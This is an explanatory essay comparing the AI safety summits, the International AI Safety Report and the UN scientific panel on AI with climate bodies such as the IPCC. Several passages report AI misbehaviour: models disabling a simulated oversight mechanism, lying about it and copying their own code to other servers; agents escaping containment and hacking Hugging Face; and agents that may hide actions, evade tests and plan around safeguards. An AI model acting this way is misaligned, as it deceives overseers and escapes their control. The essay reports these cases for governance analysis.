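### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and to say when they would regard a risk as intolerable. The leaders' declaration gave innovation and inclusiveness the same prominence as safety.

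France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and concentrated on investment, jobs and public benefit. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the meeting he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries and organisations signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the statement was too vague on global governance and did not address national security enough.

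India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) that for India and other developing countries, safety was closely tied to inclusion, and that they also needed fair access to data and computing power. The members of the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics had wanted much the same forty years earlier.

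The later summits gave more attention to countries that had no AI industry and little reason to care about the most advanced models, so the change was not simply a decline. But each host chose its summit's subject, and after Seoul no host put catastrophic risk first.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Macron returned to the subject on 9 November 2026, at a meeting of about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of whom joined by video. By then, as Scott reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), rogue AI agents had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. The meeting produced the Paris Call, which lists loss of control among the risks that need attention. Its full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

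The governments, companies and researchers behind it agreed to:

- build a common framework for testing the most advanced models, and publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format
- share timely information on serious cyber incidents and failures of control, including early signs of serious harm
- give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much to their judgement. The Villach scientists had similarly hedged their request about a convention. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak to be effective.

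The official lists of signatories don't quite match. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The Dutch list from the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI. The statement was still open to endorsements, according to the Canadian page, so the three extra countries probably joined late. The French text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian text does not.

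The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, although the American Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers in the United States produced 64.5 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024, and developers in China 24.2 per cent. The governments with authority over almost nine-tenths of the notable models have therefore promised nothing under the Call. Three of the largest American developers did sign, so the companies' promises matter more than the governments'.

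### How experts write the Safety Report

Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, six months after Bletchley, and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit.

More than 30 people, led by the chair, write the report, and over 100 experts contribute in some way. Outside specialists comment on early drafts of the sections. The team then sends a combined draft to three groups: senior advisers from universities and research institutes, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel for the 2026 edition had one member each from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union. Australia's nominee the year before was a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian government's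 page *Second key update* (2025). Officials with this kind of background can follow the research, as the weather service directors at the WMO could.

The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers consider it and "incorporate it where appropriate", with full discretion over the content. Government delegates don't go through a summary line by line, so no government can hold up a sentence or trade it for another. This means the writers can work faster than the IPCC's authors, and readers don't have to wonder which findings diplomats removed.

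No government has agreed to any of the findings in the International AI Safety Report, so a minister who dislikes the report can ignore it without contradicting anything the government has approved. The United States is not among the 29 countries that nominated panel members in 2026, although American companies build most of the systems under review. Under the IPCC's procedure, it would have had to argue against particular sentences in front of the authors.

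The report is also more British and Western than the list of nominees suggests. Nine of the 14 people in its secretariat work for Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, a Montreal research institute with which Bengio is affiliated. Nearly all the writers work in North America or Europe, though the senior advisers include scientists from Brazil, Chile and China. Bolin's warning about countries left out of assessments applies here too, because commenting on a finished draft gives a nominee a much smaller part in the report than writing it would.

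AI changes too fast for an annual report to stay current, so the team also publishes short updates. It published two in late 2025. The first covered capabilities, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management.

### What the 2026 edition found

The second edition is narrower in scope than the first. It concentrates on risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It covers evidence up to December 2025.

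By then at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The report also gives a longer trend, with task length doubling about every seven months from 2019. That is a factor of 3.3 a year, which is consistent with the past year's increase.

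On misuse, the report cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. On work, the report estimates that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, but others found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

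The International AI Safety Report divides the problem of loss of control into three questions: whether AI systems will be able to undermine human control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity. Researchers had seen early signs of the first two in laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In the same study, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own code to new servers. The report still judged that the systems of 2025 could not cause a loss of control, because they failed on long tasks and lost track of their progress.

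That judgement was soon out of date. By November 2026, Scott was describing AI systems that could complete sophisticated plans in the real world over time. The report had warned that the timing was uncertain and that the relevant abilities were improving, so it was not exactly wrong. But an official who read only the summary in February could easily have overestimated how much time was left.

### How the report handles disagreement

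Some experts cited in the International AI Safety Report think AI could plausibly cause human extinction. Others think that the necessary abilities will never develop, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report does not try to settle this dispute, which it attributes to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do and how people will deploy them. It likewise leaves the dispute over jobs open, tracing it partly to disagreement about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. For progress up to 2030, it uses four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to acceleration.

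The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement much better than the AAAI panel of 2009, which did not explain its scepticism. A reader of the report can see what new evidence would favour one side. But its section on loss of control gives no probability, and a minister cannot tell from words like "some" and "others" whether the sceptics are a tenth of the field or half of it. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may act badly if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait for proof. It makes no specific recommendations about which risk to take.

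### Bletchley beside Villach

| | Villach, 1985 | Bletchley Park, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Convened by | WMO, UNEP and ICSU | The British government |
| Who came | 89 scientists and other specialists, as individuals | Ministers and officials for their governments, with company heads, researchers and campaigners |
| International assessment beforehand | A three-year SCOPE study | None; the summit commissioned one |
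| What they agreed | Warming of 1.5 to 4.5°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide | Catastrophic harm is possible, with no estimate of how likely or how soon |
| What governments were to do | Use the findings in policy, work with scientists and have the subject reassessed | Co-operate on research and testing, and meet again |

At Bletchley, governments accepted the danger in principle and then asked scientists to look into it. This was almost the reverse of Villach, where scientists had finished an assessment and were trying to get governments to listen. The summit's guest list was closer to that of the 1988 Toronto conference, where politicians, companies and campaigners outnumbered the scientists. Unlike Toronto, which produced an emissions target, Bletchley produced no numbers.

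The independent experts at Villach both judged the evidence and told governments what to do about it. For AI, different people do these two jobs. The Safety Report is also independent of governments, but it makes no recommendations, while ministers at the summits make promises without having to say how they judge the evidence. Bengio comes closest to doing both, much as Bolin did for climate. He chairs the report, and LawZero, the safety organisation he founded, endorsed the Paris Call. A sceptic might object that the chair has taken a side, but Good and Vinge had no comparable standing in AI research, and their warnings had no effect.

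Dependence on a single government is a serious weakness. The sponsors of Villach could call scientists back to the same problem, but no standing body could insist that delegates to the AI summits return to what they had said at Bletchley. The four summits took place within 27 months under four titles. Britain itself turned towards national security in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But a single government could also move quickly. The interim report took six months, whereas the SCOPE study took about three years. Britain has also kept supporting the report while the summits moved on to other subjects.

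AI also differs from climate in who holds the evidence. Anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide, and in 1985 the main climate models belonged to public laboratories. Training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so outsiders can't repeat the work. Companies know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how the model performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. They also have more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. For some findings, such as how criminals use AI in cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues rely partly on the companies' own analyses.

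Even access would not completely solve the problem. Models are increasingly able to tell a test from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Keeling did not face this difficulty when he measured carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa. The Paris Call's promises to publish test results and report failures of control address part of the problem, but its signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for sharing incident reports would help.

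## The UN scientific panel on AI compared with the IPCC

The UN scientific panel on AI is the closest thing yet to an IPCC for AI. It belongs to the UN, it must report every year, and its 40 members come from all the UN's regions, whereas the International AI Safety Report relies heavily on Britain. But governments do not sit on the panel or approve what it writes. In that respect it is more like the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG), the small expert group that the IPCC displaced.

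### From an advisory body to a resolution

*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI, traces the panel to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres first proposed in 2020. In September 2024 the advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. That month the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology in which it decided to create both.

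Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) describes months of difficult negotiations. The General Assembly adopted the outcome, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

The negotiators narrowed the panel's subject between drafts. *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a United Nations draft from June, stated only that the resolution did not touch military AI. The draft of 17 July added that the activities of the panel and the dialogue were limited to the non-military domain, and this wording survived. Governments don't approve the panel's findings, but they decided in advance that it would not study weapons. In the 1980s, ICSU's committee on environmental problems, which had no governments as members, was free to ask what the superpowers'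 nuclear arsenals would do to the climate.

### The vote on the members

Guterres's office received more than 2,600 candidacies from 140 countries, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, and he recommended a list of 40. The Assembly voted on the list in February 2026 because the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

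The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The American position seems to have hardened since August, when the United States let the resolution pass without a vote. It was willing to stand alone at that meeting, where it cast the only vote against a different text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

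Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom its delegate linked to a state-owned bank. Several other delegations regretted that anyone had called a vote.

The panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight are from Africa, whereas the AGGG had one member from the whole developing world. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, with Guterres attending in New York, and met in person in Madrid in April.

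### What the negotiators argued about

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the AI panel's members three-year terms, which they serve in a personal capacity. They must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and can issue shorter thematic briefs when they think it necessary. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

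Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, gives the fullest account of the bargaining in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Governments disagreed most about how independent the panel should be from them. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

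In 1987 American officials insisted on an intergovernmental body for climate because no government had approved what the scientists wrote at Villach. Oweke doesn't explain why rich countries took the opposite view on AI. They may simply have wanted credible science, but developing countries would also have outnumbered them in any plenary of UN members. Oweke represented one side in these talks, but the resolution fits his account, since it gives governments no role in the panel's work beyond appointing its members and hearing from its chairs.

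Nearly everyone agreed that technology companies should not influence the panel, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. There is a case for including some company employees, because companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025 and keep much of what they know about them private. However, these members help assess their employers' products, and no one outside the panel has to approve its text.

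Governments also wanted to protect the panel from UN agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations. According to Oweke, governments did not want to leave the job of supporting the panel to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to draw on a working group of many agencies. However, the head of that office now coordinates the panel's secretariat, whose staff also come from agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. Three editors from the United Nations University answer to the panel on content.

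The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules, so they did not specify how the panel should choose evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of governments decides these matters. The AI panel has to write its own rules, and after the February vote Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on them and publish them. The sponsors of the AGGG had also left its mandate vague, and governments later complained about its membership and how far its advice went.

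The General Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. The UN supports it "within existing resources". States, companies and foundations can also make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The panel's donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and one private organisation, the Omidyar Network Fund.

### The preliminary report

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, after more than 60 online meetings and three days in person. The report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) covers much more than the Safety Report, including schools, farming, children's rights, elections and minority languages. Its breadth is closer to that of the IPCC, which assesses impacts and responses as well as physical science.

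The panel found "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. It also found that developers of the most advanced systems largely design the safety tests for those systems. Government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

The panel described an industry concentrated in two countries. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries had 10 per cent. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The panel also cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

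Some of the most useful passages are about people the industry largely overlooks. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya, but machine translation into or out of the language has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". In India, by contrast, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. That programme worked because a network of clinics already existed to treat the patients it identified.

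The panel drew no confident conclusions about whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how it will affect jobs, or how much it increases the risk of a deliberate pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, but found little evidence about which work.

### Weaknesses of the first report

The panel had three months to write its report and planned to consult outside experts more widely only afterwards. The IPCC's first outside review alone normally takes eight weeks. More review would have helped. For example, the panel writes that pupils gained from well-designed AI tools when their teachers were well prepared, but it cites only a 2017 article about One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children computers. A specialist in education would probably have noticed the mismatch.

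The panel's report is also not fully independent of the Safety Report. Its central idea is that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. It cites the Safety Report for this idea and for its finding about developers' goodwill. Bengio chairs both bodies, so a minister who reads the same warning in both reports should not treat it as two independent warnings.

The panel's members say that they broadly agree with the findings but that nobody is expected to endorse every point. That is reasonable for 40 people from so many disciplines. But the Assembly's member states had wanted a shared basis of evidence, and it would be more useful to know which findings divided the panel and how evenly.

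Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the panel's definition of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped that phrase in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 also omitted it but still described systems as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor design. It describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and treats data as a kind of experience. Salvaggio argues that this removes the people who build AI from view, and that policies based on the report will repeat the omission. He connects the omission to Bengio's concern with AI that acts in ways its designers did not expect.

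Salvaggio is right about the definition, which matters because legislators copy definitions from one another. His criticism is less fair to the rest of the report. Elsewhere the panel writes that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, and Salvaggio himself quotes a passage attributing harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. Government approval would not necessarily have produced a better definition, since some governments at the IPCC have tried to keep the words "fossil fuel" out of its outlines.

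Another complaint concerns the panel's financial ties. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Candidates must disclose their interests when nominated, and members must do so throughout their terms. But the resolution doesn't define when a conflict is serious enough to exclude someone, and there is no plenary to decide this.

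### The Geneva dialogue

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations had five days to read a report of nearly 60 pages, enough time to be briefed on it but hardly enough to form a national position.

The dialogue is open to companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. It lasts at most two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its agenda includes safe systems, human oversight, open-source software, and the shortage of skills and computing power in poorer countries. The co-chairs write a summary, so governments do not have to agree on a text. In form it is closer to the 1988 Toronto conference than to the negotiations that produced the climate convention.

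The second dialogue, planned for New York in May 2027, should go a little further than the first, because the resolution instructs its co-chairs to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments can also use that review to decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

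### The brief on OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face's systems. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in its record of AI incidents, dates the attack to 11–13 July. The panel released its first thematic brief on the incident on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack ended, as world leaders gathered in New York.

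The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in a press release that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control today's AI agents, let alone more capable ones. The obvious lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected and safeguards were falling behind. The panel was more concerned by the possibility that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If so, improving today's safeguards might not be enough, because future agents could understand them and plan around them.

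The UN panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty about that risk as evidence that AI will remain controllable. In this it was more careful than the AAAI panel had been in 2009. The UN panel compared AI with aviation and medicine, where people report accidents and outsiders investigate them, but warned that these practices might not be enough for agents that are hard to monitor.

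Thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to Oweke, and the panel issued this one in an unedited version. One incident is also a narrow basis for general conclusions about training methods, although the panel compared it with other research. Still, governments had an international scientific opinion on a major failure within one summer, while the IPCC's quickest products took about six months.

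### Guterres's call for a framework

Guterres began asking for more than evidence that autumn. On 16 September he said that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated and nobody could verify them (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. As a first step, governments could agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

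He told the Security Council the next day that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But the first danger he described was AI in warfare, including targeting and the control of nuclear weapons. The panel cannot supply evidence on that, because governments excluded military uses from its work.

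Guterres is asking for an agreement that the United States does not want, much as Mostafa Tolba of UNEP did after Villach. In 1986 American officials could answer Tolba by proposing an assessment first. The assessment of AI already exists, so governments that want to delay an agreement will need another reason, and the United States can cite its objection to the UN's involvement. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, and his successor may not share his priorities.

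### The panel beside the AGGG and the IPCC

| | AGGG, 1986–90 | IPCC, since 1988 | UN scientific panel on AI, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Seven experts chosen by WMO, UNEP and ICSU | 195 governments; volunteer scientists write the reports | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| Mandate | Review studies of greenhouse gases every two years; unclear on policy | Assess the science, impacts and possible responses | Assess opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military; no policy prescriptions |
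| Money | Almost none; a foundation paid for the related workshops | Voluntary contributions to a trust fund | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| Review | No formal procedure | Outside experts, then experts and governments | Rules left to the panel; it may consult outsiders informally |
| Government approval | None | Line by line for the summary | None |
| Speed | Four volumes after four years | Under two years for the first assessment, now six or seven | Under four months for the first report, ten weeks for the first brief |
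| Link to negotiations | None of its own | Supplied findings for the 1992 climate convention | Presents its report to a yearly dialogue; no treaty talks yet |

The UN panel has a stronger position than the AGGG had. The panel's co-chairs can brief the General Assembly twice a year, while the AGGG's members did not have to report to anyone. An Assembly majority also chose the panel's members, so governments cannot complain that a few international officials picked them in private. The two bodies are most alike in their funding and their vague rules.

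### Should governments approve the findings?

Speed is a good reason to leave governments out. IPCC members have failed for almost three years to agree on when to publish their next reports. A delay that long is bad for climate science, and it would make most findings about AI worthless. In February 2026 the Safety Report judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that judgement was out of date within the year.

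Government approval would probably have weakened the first report too. The panel wrote that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", and it named the countries. The United States and China would both have had reasons to object, and under the IPCC's consensus rule either could have held up the sentence. Despite its mandate not to prescribe policy, the panel also wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. A delegation opposed to regulation would surely have tried to remove that statement.

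The argument for involving governments is that they don't have to act on findings they had no part in. The AGGG faded partly because governments did not feel involved, and the ministers who receive the panel's report can likewise ignore it. IPCC meetings also trained officials from perhaps 50 governments, who then knew enough to negotiate. Officials need such training even more for AI than they did for climate. Weather services already employed people who understood the atmosphere, but according to the panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced AI models. They will not gain that expertise from two days of dialogue a year.

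Governments also want more control over scientific advice when more money is at stake, as they did when they moved from ozone to climate. The panel reports that the largest American cloud companies were on course to invest about $770 billion in 2026, five times as much as in 2023. So some governments will probably use the 2027 review to ask for more influence over the panel.

However, a government can approve a summary without committing itself to the findings. The United States let the IPCC's 2018 summary pass without endorsing all of it, and has since left the IPCC. A plenary on AI would have let the American government obstruct the findings without obliging it to accept them. Taking part is most likely to influence governments that have few experts of their own and no settled position, and they could take part without having a veto.

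On balance, the panel is better off without line-by-line approval, at least while the technology is changing this fast. It could still let governments suggest questions and comment on a draft, and then publish the comments with its replies, as the IPCC does. This would add some weeks to an annual report and need not affect the briefs. It would give officials a reason to read the text closely and would make any pressure on the members visible. The panel could adopt this procedure itself, because the resolution left the rules open. But large governments would probably send the most comments, and industry groups might work through those governments, as they have at the IPCC.

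### Other models

Governments could go further and create an intergovernmental body, as Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023. The biodiversity platform, which Oweke describes, has a plenary and works faster than the IPCC, but its assessments still take about three years, which is slow for AI. A plenary would be better suited to questions where evidence builds up over years and countries need common measures, such as how AI affects employment or how to compare safety laws.

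Researchers could also produce a consensus through one of their own large conferences. The organisers would commission reviews of the main questions, have specialists referee them, and ask participants how far they agreed with each conclusion. This could show how many experts are sceptical about loss of control, which neither existing report does. No government could block the result, and the organisers could repeat the exercise every year to track changes in opinion.

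The panel of AI researchers that reported at a conference in 2009 reached mainly other researchers, and a conference today would have the same trouble reaching ministries. Many participants would work for AI companies, and few would come from the countries the UN panel was designed to include. Governments could also learn little about schools or elections from a vote among AI specialists. A conference could do the technical work well if the UN panel then used the results and took them to governments, much as WMO and UNEP relied on the academic scientists whom ICSU brought in.

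The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggests a permanent UN platform open to every country. It notes that developers, governments and scientists already meet at summits, standards bodies and industry forums, but that each of these is partial or temporary. A permanent platform would help with the panel's most serious handicap, that companies hold much of the evidence. It would depend on American companies continuing to attend after their own government had told the UN to stay out of the subject. Some might, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call in November 2026 although the United States did not.
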